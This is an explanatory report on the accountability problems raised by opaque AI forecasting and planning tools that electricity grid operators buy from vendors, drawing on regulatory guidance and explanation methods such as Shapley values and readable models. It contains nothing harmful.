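# AI tools that grid operators buy but cannot explain, and who answers for the decisions

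## What grid operators decide and where bought AI enters

Electricity grid operators run electricity networks or systems. Some keep supply equal to demand across a whole region, some own the high-voltage lines, and some run the local wires that reach homes and businesses. All of them depend on forecasts and calculations, and they now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of this work. On the grid, AI mostly means machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from past data rather than following rules written by a programmer, as older software does. Operators build some of these tools themselves and buy others from a vendor, the company that supplies the tool or the model inside it.

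Discussions of such tools often use four terms. Opacity means that a person who must use or answer for an output cannot find out why the tool produced it. An explanation shows which inputs, assumptions and steps led to an output, in a form the user can check. Accountability is the duty to give reasons for a decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated recommendations without adequate checking, or to miss problems that the tool fails to flag.

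An engineer can be accountable for a decision that rests on an opaque output, and operators are aware of this. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024), written by staff of a large US operator, lists lack of explainability among the business risks of AI because it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain what a trained model produces.

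### The organisations

A system operator balances electricity supply and demand. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) does this for 90% of the Texas load, with about 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). PJM Interconnection covers all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. In Great Britain, the operator is the National Energy System Operator (NESO), a publicly owned body that also plans the future system. ERCOT, PJM and the California Independent System Operator are non-profits with no shareholders. None of these organisations owns the lines it directs power across.

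Transmission owners own the high-voltage lines. In England and Wales the owner is National Grid, a shareholder-owned company that also owns local networks in Britain and the north-eastern United States. Distribution companies run the lower-voltage network between the transmission lines and the customer. Shareholders own Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, while the state owns the New York Power Authority, which generates power and owns transmission lines. In parts of the United States, a single utility generates, transmits and distributes electricity and balances supply and demand, so it may make every decision described below.

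Ownership affects who pays for a mistake. A regulator can make the shareholders of a for-profit network company cover some wasteful spending. A non-profit system operator has no shareholder profits to absorb waste, so most of its spending, wasteful or not, is passed on to the companies that use the system and then to their customers.

### Decisions in minutes and decisions in years

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption continuously. Balancing means keeping the two equal by instructing generators, storage and flexible users. In Britain, the control room monitors frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply, and keeps it close to 50 hertz. The work begins a day or more ahead, with a schedule of which plants should be ready, and ends with instructions minutes before the power flows. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy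 system* (2026) reports over 200,000 balancing instructions in June 2025, ten times the figure for December 2023.

Forecasts are sometimes wrong and equipment sometimes fails, so the system operator also holds reserve, which is spare generation or flexible demand kept ready. The operator pays for reserve whether or not it uses it.

In Britain, NESO pays for these actions and recovers the money through a charge on electricity suppliers, who pass it on to customers in their prices. NESO's *Incentives June 2026 (Q1) Report* (2026) puts the cost of balancing at £844 million from April to June 2026, against a benchmark of £839 million. NESO's demand forecasts were off by an average of 803 megawatts in the same quarter, about a quarter worse than the five-year average of 636, and it blames difficult weather, including record temperatures. These totals cover the whole operation, so they give an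 idea of how much a better or worse forecast can affect costs, but readers can't work out from them how much any AI tool saved or cost.

Network companies make investment decisions more slowly. They decide which transformer to replace, where to build a line and how to connect a new wind farm or data centre. A regulator (Ofgem in Britain, state and federal commissions in the United States) reviews the spending, and the company then recovers it from customers, plus a return, through network charges, usually over decades.

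Capacity procurement, also done years ahead, means paying in advance for enough power sources to be available in a future season or year. Planners set the amount with a loss of load expectation, the expected number of days or hours in a period when supply falls short of demand. Britain's standard is three hours a year; PJM and many other US operators plan for one day in ten years. Suppliers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on.

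Errors in daily operation and in long-term planning have different consequences. The control room can correct a bad demand forecast within the hour, and customers pay for the correction once, though in the worst case it takes a power cut. If a company replaces a transformer ten years too early, customers keep paying for it through network charges long after everyone has forgotten which model recommended it.

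### Where the tools sit

Most uses of AI on the grid fall into eight places.

| Place | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting | Weather, calendar, past consumption | Expected demand for each period | Scheduling staff and dispatch software |
| Wind and solar forecasting | Weather forecasts, satellite images, plant measurements | Expected output, sometimes with a range | Scheduling staff and dispatch software |
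| Reserve setting | Past forecast errors, expected conditions | Amount of reserve to hold | Staff who buy and schedule reserve |
| Dispatch advice | Forecasts, plant limits, prices, network limits | Suggested schedule or instructions | Control room engineers |
| Alarm and outage management | Sensor readings, outage reports, storm data | Grouped alarms, likely faults, repair times | Control room staff and field crews |
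| Equipment failure prediction | Sensor readings, inspection images, repair history | Failure probability or ranked list | Asset managers, then the investment committee |
| Connection studies | Applications, network model, queue of projects | Estimate of spare capacity, flagged problems | Planning engineers |
| Long-term planning | Demand growth, project records, plant closures | Future peaks, likely new plants | Planners, regulators and capacity buyers |

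Forecasting is the most settled of these. ERCOT runs two machine learning tools of its own. One predicts how much charge the batteries on its system hold, individually and in total, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can cut their use at short notice. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. The main forecast averages seven models, with a neural network as an additional source for some extreme weather. ERCOT staff see the results in an internal web tool and use them to spot and analyse market problems.

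In Britain, NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy and Action Plan* (2026) also includes a demand forecasting tool that applies AI to time series. Under Project Volta, its programme to bring AI into the control room, NESO budgeted £1.6 million for a real-time demand predictor and scheduled the project from January 2025 to February 2026.

The right amount of reserve depends on how wrong the forecast might be. NESO counts its Dynamic Reserve Setting model among its AI tools. ERCOT still calculates its need for reserve and similar services once a year, and admits that this can underestimate what the system needs at times. It lists a machine learning forecast of that need as a possible future use.

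The clearest example of dispatch advice is another part of Volta, the Advanced Scheduling Adviser. NESO's staff decide which generating units to schedule, from a day ahead to four hours ahead, through a largely manual analysis of 47 steps. According to NESO's *Volta*, a summary of the £1 million project, NESO wanted to find out whether an AI tool could recommend schedules and test scenarios in place of staff. It hoped to save time, take better account of batteries, and depend less on a few scarce experts. Depending less on those experts carries a risk, because they are also the people best able to tell when a recommended schedule is wrong. The project began in May 2025, with a planned end in February 2026, and aimed to produce a proof of concept, several steps short of a working control room tool.

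Alarm and outage tools sort information that arrives faster than people can read it. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that California's system operator was preparing to pilot Genie, generative AI software from the vendor OATI, on the outage reports that its engineers otherwise search by keyword. Such tools help little if operators don't know how to act on the output, which was the main problem with a project at PJM. Its staff trained a model to find anomalies in local demand and could watch a storm cross the map as the anomalies appeared. But Walter and colleagues report that nobody could say what the control room should do about the anomalies, and PJM dropped the project.

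Predicting equipment failure is mainly the job of the network companies. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reported in September 2026 that Consolidated Edison uses AI to find potential equipment problems before they affect customers, and that the New York Power Authority has used it on drone data to manage trees and other vegetation. In Britain, *From Risk to Resilience* (Rhodes, Teng and colleagues, 2026) urges local network companies to move from "fix-on-fail" to "predict-and-prevent", which suggests that much of the local network is still repaired only after something breaks.

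Connection studies have drawn new money because projects wait years for them. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to speed up the studies, along with tools for operations and for supporting operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). PJM announced in April 2025 that it would work on its connection process with Google and Tapestry, a grid software project of Google's parent company Alphabet. In New York, National Grid has deployed a system called GridCARE to free up capacity for large customers. National Grid's British distribution business is at an earlier stage, with a project led by the consultancy Baringa (2026) that aims to pick one use of AI in handling connection applications and develop it into a proof of concept.

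ERCOT sees a use in long-term planning for models that predict which proposed power plants developers will build, but it has not yet examined the idea in detail.

### Bought, built, shared and open

Whether an operator built or bought a tool affects how much it can find out about it. ERCOT built its battery and flexible-load forecasts in house, so the people who chose the models and the data work in the same organisation as the users. PJM's document chatbot runs on a bought product, Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Staff loaded the public manuals and tariff into it and tested for several months how well it found information. A wrong answer from the chatbot wastes an employee's time or misleads someone who does not check the manual. GridCARE at National Grid is also an outside system, but it bears much more directly on an investment decision.

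NESO is developing Volta with outside partners. It names Mesh AI, AFRY and Faculty AI as partners on separate projects, and a study of the models that feed the dispatch software involved the Smith Institute, two universities, Google X and IBM. Ahmadi acknowledges in *Volta programme* that the overall design, which NESO treats as its "North star", came from Tapestry. NESO pays for the work and its engineers shape it, but no single party necessarily understands the whole system.

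Open source is the fourth route. Open Climate Fix, a British non-profit that publishes the code for its solar forecasting models, worked on solar forecasts with NESO's predecessor. Anyone can read that code, but reading it is not enough to explain why a trained model predicted low output on a given afternoon.

These categories overlap. PJM staff built a forecast of power flows to and from neighbouring grids with XGBoost, a free and open library for machine learning. It performed very well on some of those connections, but PJM ended the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain it. Many operators face similar competing pressures to build and to buy. PJM cannot use vendors that fail to show they can protect its confidential data, and security rules limit ERCOT's use of outside cloud computing, so both have reason to build their own tools. But ERCOT has long hired for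 knowledge of power systems and concedes that few of its staff are prepared to develop machine learning software, which gives it a reason to buy.

### How far a tool may act alone

In the control room, a person generally decides whether AI output becomes an instruction. PJM researchers successfully tested a partly machine-learning method for choosing which customers to disconnect when several lines are at risk at once, as happened to PJM in a 2022 storm. But participants in an internal discussion concluded that an operator would have to verify each plan before PJM sent it to a transmission owner. NESO's late-2025 roadmap for Volta includes a "shadowing" period for the demand predictor and the scheduling adviser, in which a tool runs alongside staff, who still make the decisions. The longer-term vision is looser and includes "enhanced or automated" decision support.

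Even when a person makes the final decision, people may not have checked every step leading to it. ERCOT, like other US system operators, relies on a conventional optimisation program, not AI, to select the cheapest workable mix of plants every few minutes and send out targets automatically. ERCOT traced most of its pricing anomalies to faulty data going into that program, and found that some could go unnoticed for more than six months. A wrong number can therefore pass through automatic software and affect prices without anyone approving it. An AI forecast fed into such a program would affect prices in the same way, though this case is not evidence of how reliable AI forecasts are. ERCOT is now developing a machine learning tool to catch these errors.

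Investment decisions are made more slowly, which leaves more time for review. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop series on AI in investment decisions favoured a "human-led, AI-assisted decision environment". This finding records what participants think good practice should be and doesn't show how closely an investment committee questions a ranked list of transformers.

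### How widespread the tools are

The broadest recent evidence for Britain is in the *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026), published on 8 June. Lucy Yu, the government-appointed AI Champion for Clean Energy, drew on four roundtables, more than 40 interviews and two national surveys with around 80 responses in total. One survey went only to technology providers and research organisations, the other to utilities and network companies.

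Yu found AI already in use in grid operation, maintenance, planning and markets, but judged its application "partial rather than systemic". Four obstacles came up repeatedly: data that exists but can't be used in operation, difficulty moving from pilots to routine use, uncertainty about how to test and govern the tools, and a shortage of skills and readiness. Yu says promising tools stay in trials because one company often carries the cost and risk while the benefits spread across the whole system. Yu considers more autonomous operation neither mature nor common anywhere in the world.

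Yu does not say how many of the 80 responses came from companies that sell or study AI, how many tools are in service, or how many operators use them. The plan is therefore good evidence of where AI is appearing and what holds it back, but weak evidence of how much of the grid depends on it. Yu's full review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, followed in September 2026 and recommended, among other things, clear governance as autonomy increases.

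On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days, along with their policies for those uses. The commission's definition covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards objectives set by people, so a demand forecasting tool belongs in the inventory even if it never issues an instruction.

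## Why the buyer often cannot explain the output

An inventory like New York's records which AI tools a utility uses, but the utility may still be unable to find out why a tool produced a particular number. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of this opacity, using spam filters and handwriting recognition as examples. A model's owner may keep it secret, the people who deal with it may lack the technical skill to read it, and a learned model may be too complex for anyone to follow, including its makers. Burrell separated the three because they need different remedies. Disclosure or an outside audit can deal with secrecy and training can supply missing skills, but a model may still be too complex to understand after these measures.

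### Secrecy, skill and complexity in a purchase

A vendor that sells the same forecast to several customers has a commercial reason to hide its method, and British guidance accepts this. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) asks companies to be open about data sources and the logic behind a recommendation, but adds that transparency "does not necessarily require disclosure of proprietary code or datasets". Burrell noted another motive for secrecy: spammers could evade a filter if they knew its rules. Similarly, a generator that knew exactly what a reserve-setting tool responds to might change its declared availability to raise its payments, so the operator may also want some secrecy, at least towards the market.

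PJM is an example of the second source, lack of skill. Walter and colleagues write that staff should ideally combine knowledge of grid operations with data science, and in 2023 PJM opened an online Analytics Academy for all employees. By the time of their 2024 paper, 333 people had spent nearly 4,000 hours on it. An average of about twelve hours is enough to learn to question a chart but far too little to learn to audit another company's model. Energy Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre that interviewed people in the sector about AI risks to networks, also lists assessing AI tools among the skills the industry needs to build. A buyer without those skills may not know what to ask the vendor for or how to judge the answer.

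Complexity is the hardest of the three to remove. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations that use numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights, often millions of them, until the errors on past data are small. Engineers don't choose the weights individually, so a manual can't give a reason for each one. Some years ago, Utility Dive interviewed researchers at US national laboratories who were training neural networks to respond to sudden voltage changes. In early simulations, the networks reacted within milliseconds and prevented cascading outages. But Qiuhua Huang, one of the researchers, said that "arguably we don't know exactly" how a network gets from its inputs to its decision.

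Designers can reduce this complexity. The Smith Institute supplies a model that recommends how much reserve NESO should hold. According to its project page, *National Energy System Operator*, the model has to show control room engineers what contributes to each recommended amount, and experts can change how much risk it accepts and see the effect on cost. The page is the supplier's own description, so it is good evidence of what the designers intended, but it doesn't show whether engineers find the reasons useful during a busy shift.

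### What buying adds

Burrell's three sources of opacity can affect even a model that an operator builds for itself. Buying a model adds others, beginning with the vendor's own suppliers. A vendor of solar forecasts may take weather predictions from one organisation and satellite images from another, rent its computing from a third, and start from a model that someone else trained. The vendor may then be no better able to explain its inputs than the operator is.

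Several buyers can also depend on the same hidden supplier. Frontier Economics (2026), a consultancy responding to an Ofgem consultation, argues that only a body that can see the whole sector can identify patterns that arise because firms share models, data sources or suppliers. Even an operator that buys two forecasts to check one against the other may be misled if both use the same weather prediction, because they can agree and both be wrong.

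Many vendors run the model on their own computers. The operator sends a request and gets a number back, but has no copy of the model to rerun and can't keep earlier versions. The operator may never see the training data either. Ofgem recommends that companies keep versions of their training datasets and record the weaknesses and assumptions in them. Without that record, a buyer can't know, for example, that a solar forecasting model has learned from only a handful of days with snow on the panels.

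Operators also withhold data from vendors, often for security reasons like PJM's, and the gaps can distort a model's training. If an operator orders some solar farms to cut their output without telling the vendor which ones, the model will learn to attribute the low readings to the weather. Sometimes the operator lacks the data too. Walter and colleagues note that PJM sees total demand and demand at pricing points, while local utilities hold the customer-level data that could help explain it. Some dispute that so much energy data needs to stay closed. BusinessGreen's *Energy industry warns grid is running on 'coal-age data'* (2026) reported on an open letter in October that urged the UK government to open up priority datasets, arguing that better access could cut bills.

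Retraining without notice also makes the output harder to explain. Vendors have good reasons to retrain, because a model loses accuracy when conditions no longer resemble its training data. For example, weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by an average of 10.4% during the coronavirus restrictions of March to May 2020. PJM's staff find it hard to tell when a gradual decline in accuracy justifies retraining. The vendor makes that decision for a hosted model, and unless the contract requires notice, the buyer may see only that the output has changed.

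### A solar forecast from satellite to screen

Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026), citing the September review, reported that Open Climate Fix halved solar forecasting errors for NESO by combining weather forecasts, satellite imagery and live solar readings. According to the review, this saved £30 million a year in reserve costs. These figures show that better forecasts are valuable, but not whether an engineer can explain any individual forecast.

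Suppose an operator buys a forecast for noon tomorrow from a vendor that, unlike Open Climate Fix, keeps its code closed and hosts the model itself. The forecast uses the same three kinds of data, and the numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | What happens | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The vendor receives predicted cloud and sunshine, recent satellite images, and live readings from a sample of solar sites | Similar weather forecasts and images from other sources, but perhaps not the ones the vendor used, nor the list of sites |
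| Preparing data | Software matches times and places, rejects odd readings and fills gaps | Usually nothing |
| Running the model | The trained model predicts that panels will produce 30% of their maximum output | Perhaps the type of model, from the sales material |
| Converting to megawatts | Software multiplies 30% by an assumed 20,000 MW of installed panels and may correct for recent errors | Usually only the result |
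| Delivering the forecast | The operator's systems receive 6,000 MW and display it | The figure, its arrival time, any range the vendor supplies, and everything its own systems do with it |

The operator can therefore see much of what goes into the tool and what comes out, but very little in between. Data preparation is easy to overlook, yet it can determine whether a tool is usable at all. Walter and colleagues describe a PJM project to use the text of outage tickets to detect when new transmission equipment was about to go live. Tickets from different companies needed different preparation, which created a risk of bias. PJM judged the process too complex and left the task to people. PJM's staff prepared the data themselves and could see the problem, but the buyer of a finished forecast might not.

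Even after noon has passed, the operator can't check the noon solar forecast against a perfect measurement. Most rooftop panels in Britain send no live reading to the control room, so the national "actual" figure for solar is partly an estimate scaled up from a sample. Control room staff see much of the solar output only indirectly, as lower demand on the high-voltage lines.

### When the figure moves by 300 megawatts

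Now suppose the screen shows 6,000 MW in the evening and 5,700 MW the next morning, both for the same noon. The change would not look alarming, since it is less than half of NESO's average error in forecasting demand in spring 2026. But how the engineer should respond depends on the cause. If the weather has changed, the new figure is probably better. If a data feed has failed, the old figure may be better. If the vendor has updated the model, the engineer needs to know how well the new version performs before relying on it.

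To tell these causes apart, the operator would need:

- the weather predictions behind both figures, with their issue times, and ideally a second forecast that uses a different weather source
- a log of which satellite images and site readings arrived, when they arrived, and what the software put in place of any that were missing
- the installed capacity assumed each time
- a version number on each forecast and a dated record of every update or retraining
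- the figure as the vendor sent it, to rule out a fault in the operator's own systems.

The cause can be as ordinary as a change in the capacity assumption. If someone corrects the vendor's record of installed solar capacity from 20,000 to 19,000 MW, a prediction of 30% of capacity falls from 6,000 to 5,700 MW, even though neither the weather nor the trained model has changed.

If several things changed overnight, the vendor can separate their effects only if it has kept the old model and both sets of inputs. Suppose the old model gives 5,930 MW on the new inputs. The inputs then account for 70 MW of the fall and the update for the other 230 MW. The split depends on which change is applied first, because the two models respond differently to the same cloud. If the new model gives 5,800 MW on the old inputs, applying the update first attributes 200 MW to the update and 100 MW to the inputs.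 Either way, the update caused most of the fall, and the engineer would know to ask about it.

An operator that receives only a number can do none of this. It can check an independent weather forecast and suspect the number if the expected sunshine has barely changed. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026), a call for evidence published in June, lists "limited approaches to real-time monitoring" among the possible problems raised in early discussions with the industry. Another is that companies have no shared understanding of what evidence is sufficient.

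Even complete records could establish only that thicker cloud caused the fall, not why the model subtracted 300 MW for that cloud when 150 MW might have been enough. This is Burrell's third source again, and addressing it requires methods for explaining or testing the model itself.

### Ofgem's five factors and its account of black boxes

In its May 2026 guidance, Ofgem defines algorithmic transparency as the degree to which "various stakeholders" can know the factors behind an output. Ofgem lists five factors but does not claim that the list is complete. Transparency therefore depends on the stakeholder, and a forecast can be fairly transparent to the vendor but opaque to the control room.

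The first is the model's type, logic and decision rules. For the solar forecast, the vendor can easily name the type, but the rules exist only as weights. The second is how the vendor trained and validated the model. An operator could reasonably ask for the training dates and for the errors by season, time of day and type of weather. The third is the data and inputs used in training, including the solar sites and years covered.

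The fourth factor is which features most influenced the output, such as expected cloud over south-west England. This information can be missing even when an operator builds the tool itself. PJM's staff built a model to find unusual bids in a market where companies insure themselves against the cost of grid congestion, but it could indicate only that a bid differed from the others, so each alert needed further investigation. The fifth factor is what the output would have been in other scenarios, for example with clearer skies or without the satellite feed.

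A vendor can cover the first three factors in a document supplied at purchase. The fourth and fifth concern a particular forecast, so somebody has to query the model again each time. Those two are more useful for explaining the 300 MW change, but the list omits the history of versions and updates. A vendor could provide all five factors for Monday's model and still leave the operator unable to explain why Tuesday's gives a different answer. Ofgem recommends change control and monitoring for shifts in behaviour elsewhere in the guidance, so a buyer needs to read those passages together with the definition.

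The definition comes in a passage on black boxes (paragraphs 6.22 to 6.25), Ofgem's term for systems that generate outputs in a way people cannot understand and quantify. Ofgem considers that these systems can be powerful and that companies can adopt them successfully, and it does not tell companies to avoid them. But it says they often bring more uncertainty, which the user has to reduce. It also warns that a malfunction may look just like normal operation unless someone does extra checks. For instance, a forecast of 5,700 MW based on a frozen satellite image would look the same on screen as a good one.

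Ofgem suggests a risk assessment, controls, testing for accuracy and bias, and comparison of outputs with reliable data or expert knowledge. It also asks for a proportionate explanation. The company must then consider the remaining uncertainty and decide whether it can tolerate the risk. This leaves a lot to the company's judgement, because the guidance describes good practice and sets no limit on how much output can go unexplained.

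### Closed code and learned rules

Some software is closed to the buyer without being mysterious in the same way. The programs that choose the cheapest workable mix of power plants are a good example. A vendor may keep the code secret, but engineers know the problem that it solves. In its simplest form, the program chooses outputs p₁, p₂ and so on for plants with running costs c₁, c₂ and so on, to

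minimise c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + …

subject to p₁ + p₂ + … = demand, with no plant or power line above its limit.

Suppose plant A costs £50 per megawatt-hour and can produce up to 400 MW, plant B costs £80, and demand is 600 MW. The cheapest way to meet demand is to take 400 MW from A and 200 MW from B. The more expensive plant runs because A is already at its limit. The operator can check this without seeing the code by adding up the outputs, comparing them with the limits and solving the problem again in a different program.

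Real dispatch problems are far larger and include start-up costs and on-off decisions. The vendor's program may stop at an answer that is close to the cheapest, or allow a small breach of a limit at a penalty, and the operator may not be able to see those choices if the code is closed. But the operator can still check the answer against a standard of correctness before any power flows. No equation defines 5,700 MW as the correct solar forecast, so the operator has to wait until noon to find out how close it was.

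Ofgem's guidance blurs this distinction slightly. Its glossary defines a black box as something people can view through its inputs and outputs without knowing how it works inside. The closed optimiser is a black box to its buyer under that definition, but not under the stricter wording in the main text, because an engineer can understand how the answer arises. The learned forecast fits both definitions.

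Grid operators have long relied on software they could not inspect. Closed code, vendor updates and a shortage of people who can read either all predate machine learning on the grid. Operators have also used weather forecasts for decades without being able to reproduce them. The pricing errors that went unnoticed for months at ERCOT came from faulty data in a conventional program. Secrecy, missing skills and most of the problems that come with buying software are therefore not specific to AI, and operators can address them with familiar remedies such as contract terms, staff training and good records.

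Ofgem slightly overstates how AI differs from other software. It says that nobody can fully test or completely explain AI, while both may be possible for other software. But nobody tests every possible state of a large dispatch program, and some machine learning models are simple enough to understand at a glance. Ofgem also describes AI as probabilistic and traditional software as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. Most trained forecasting models are also deterministic as long as nobody changes the weights, so randomness isn't what makes them hard to explain.

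More importantly, people write ordinary software to a specification, so a tester can compare the program with it, and a programmer who finds an error can usually trace it to particular lines. A learned model is trained to keep errors small on past data, but nobody specified what it should predict for a particular foggy morning. Even full disclosure would therefore not give the operator a stated reason for a prediction of 5,700 MW, just as Open Climate Fix's published code does not. Retraining can also change all the weights at once, so the vendor can't list the altered rules in a release note, and a new version may do better on average but worse in fog.

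The lack of an explanation matters more when the operator has few other ways to check the output. Participants in Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) concluded that companies should not rely on a recommendation for a major investment if nobody can explain or challenge it. A solar forecast does not need to meet that standard, because the operator can compare it with estimated output every day. A ranked list of transformers to replace may take years to prove right or wrong, so the investment committee needs the reasons behind it much more.

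## What explanations and tests can tell the buyer

Different users need different things from an explanation. According to *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026), a control room engineer needs to know why tomorrow's forecast is low before committing reserve, while regulators and investors want assurance that a model behaves sensibly. Modellers want to find out whether it has learned a quirk of the data instead of the physics of the plant. No single method meets all these needs. Most methods also show only how an output depends on the inputs, which doesn't tell a buyer whether the output is any good.

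### Dividing an output among its inputs

Shapley values, a widely used method of explaining a model's output, come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who contributed different amounts. For a forecast, the inputs are the players and the payoff is the difference between the forecast and a baseline. The usual software method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

The calculation starts with the model's output when it has no inputs. It then adds the inputs one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. The change depends on which inputs the model already has, so the method averages over every possible order. With n inputs, the credit for input i is

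φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and f(S) is the model's output when it has only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i.

Suppose a tool recommends 1,700 MW of reserve from two inputs, a cloud forecast and a wind forecast. The numbers are invented.

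| Inputs available | Recommended reserve |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 MW |
| Cloud only | 1,300 MW |
| Wind only | 1,100 MW |
| Both | 1,700 MW |

If cloud comes first, it adds 300 MW and wind then adds 400 MW. If wind comes first, it adds 100 MW and cloud then adds 600 MW. Each order has a weight of one half, so cloud gets (300 + 600) / 2 = 450 MW and wind gets (400 + 100) / 2 = 250 MW. These and the 1,000 MW baseline add up to 1,700 MW.

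None of this shows whether 1,700 MW is the right amount. Suppose a programming error adds 500 MW to every recommendation. The four figures become 1,500, 1,800, 1,600 and 2,200 MW, but cloud still gets 450 MW and wind still gets 250. The error appears only in the baseline, and nobody can tell that the baseline is wrong without knowing how much reserve the system needs.

The credits also don't show how the inputs work together. Cloud alone adds 300 MW and wind alone adds 100 MW, but both together add 700 MW. The other 300 MW arises only when the tool has both inputs, and the method splits it equally between them. Without the wind forecast, the recommendation would fall by 400 MW, not the 250 MW an engineer might expect from the credit listed next to wind.

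Oh and Jin (2026) make a more general argument of this kind about science in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model relies on, and a model is reliable if its predictions match what happens. They argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model would not show that the model works the way the world does. In the reserve example, the 450 MW figure describes the tool and doesn't establish that cloud creates 450 MW of risk on the grid.

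Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values recorded at other times and averages the results. The choice of times affects how much credit each input gets. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) used 500 training samples spread across seasons and temperatures to fill these gaps. The number of input combinations doubles with each added input, so 20 inputs give more than a million. A faster exact method exists for models made of decision trees, but other models usually require approximating the credits or combining inputs into larger groups.

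In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) used groups of inputs to explain demand forecasts for the German grid operator TransnetBW. They tested Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, two general-purpose forecasting models that can run with inputs missing. They divided the inputs into seven groups (four periods of past demand, plus holidays, temperature and sunshine) and ran each model on all 128 combinations of those groups. An explanation took about five seconds for Chronos-2 and more than six minutes for TabPFN-TS, which matters in a control room that receives new forecasts all day.

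Past demand received 89% of the credit for Chronos-2's forecasts over the year. The explanations of individual days were more useful. On 7 January, the first working day after the Christmas period, the holiday input raised the forecast, but low demand on the previous day, a public holiday, pulled it down. The forecast was too low. Finding that error required a comparison with actual demand, but the explanation helped to find its cause. Hertel and colleagues suggest adding inputs for long weekends and school holidays. *Explainability-Driven Feature Engineering for Mid-Term Electricity Load Forecasting in ERCOT's SCENT Region* (2025) similarly used SHAP to improve forecasts of peak demand in part of Texas.

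### Stand-ins, what-if comparisons and readable models

Another approach is to build a simpler model that imitates the original. LIME, a common method of this type, takes one forecast, makes many slightly altered copies of its inputs and runs the original model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the actual inputs. The formula shows which inputs matter when conditions are close to those of that forecast, but it may be badly wrong under other conditions.

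A stand-in is useful only if it follows the original closely. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tested this by trying to rebuild models' predictions from explanations alone. Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, predictions rebuilt from SHAP explanations reproduced about 80% of the variation in the models' outputs, and those rebuilt from LIME explanations about 54%. Rescaling raised LIME to 76%, so much of its shortfall came from understating the size of effects. The test combined many local explanations into one overall account, so a low score doesn't prove that LIME is wrong about any particular forecast.

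What-if comparisons, or counterfactuals, change the inputs and observe the output. In the formal definition, which Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, apply to language models, the task is to find an altered input x′ that will

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where x is the original input, f is the model and d measures how far apart two inputs are. Almost any change in the weather alters a forecast in megawatts a little, so an operator has to choose a threshold that matters, such as 1,500 MW of reserve. It also has to decide how many degrees of temperature count as much as a 10% change in cloud. A simpler comparison changes one input and reruns the model. Without the wind forecast the reserve tool recommends 1,300 MW, and without the cloud forecast 1,100. Comparisons like these provide the last of Ofgem's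 five transparency factors. They can mislead if they combine conditions that never occur together, because the model has learned nothing about those.

Designers can also make the model itself readable. An explainable boosting machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes, calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up:

output = baseline + contribution of cloud + contribution of wind + …

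Each contribution is a curve an engineer can look at, and the model is the sum of these curves, so there is no separate explanation that could fail to match it. But a plain sum couldn't reproduce the reserve tool above. It would give 1,400 MW with both inputs, and the designer would have to add a term for cloud and wind together to reach 1,700 MW.

The methods differ in what the vendor has to provide.

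| Method | Access the operator needs |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | Many runs of one version with inputs withheld or replaced, plus typical past inputs; the fast method for decision trees needs the model itself |
| Stand-in model | Many runs of one version on altered inputs, or a long record of exact inputs and outputs |
| What-if comparison | A few runs of one version on altered inputs, or many to find the smallest change that matters |
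| Readable model | The complete curves or rules, supplied again after every update |

An operator that receives only a number from a hosted tool can't use any of these methods itself. The vendor could send an explanation with each forecast, but then the operator would depend on the vendor for both. Commercial secrecy is a good reason for a vendor to refuse a copy of the model, but a weaker reason to refuse what-if comparisons, because the vendor can allow the extra runs they require without handing over its code or weights.

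### The dispute over readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks explaining opaque models is the wrong approach for decisions with serious consequences. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin 2018; journal version 2019) argues for models that people can read from the start. Rudin disputes the common belief that such models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs.

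Rudin gives an example from the grid, a project to predict electrical failures across New York City using repair tickets, manhole inspections and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But readable results helped the team find problems in the data and false assumptions about how it arose, and the most accurate models they eventually found used only a few meaningful inputs. Ranking equipment for replacement is a similar task, often with old and messy records.

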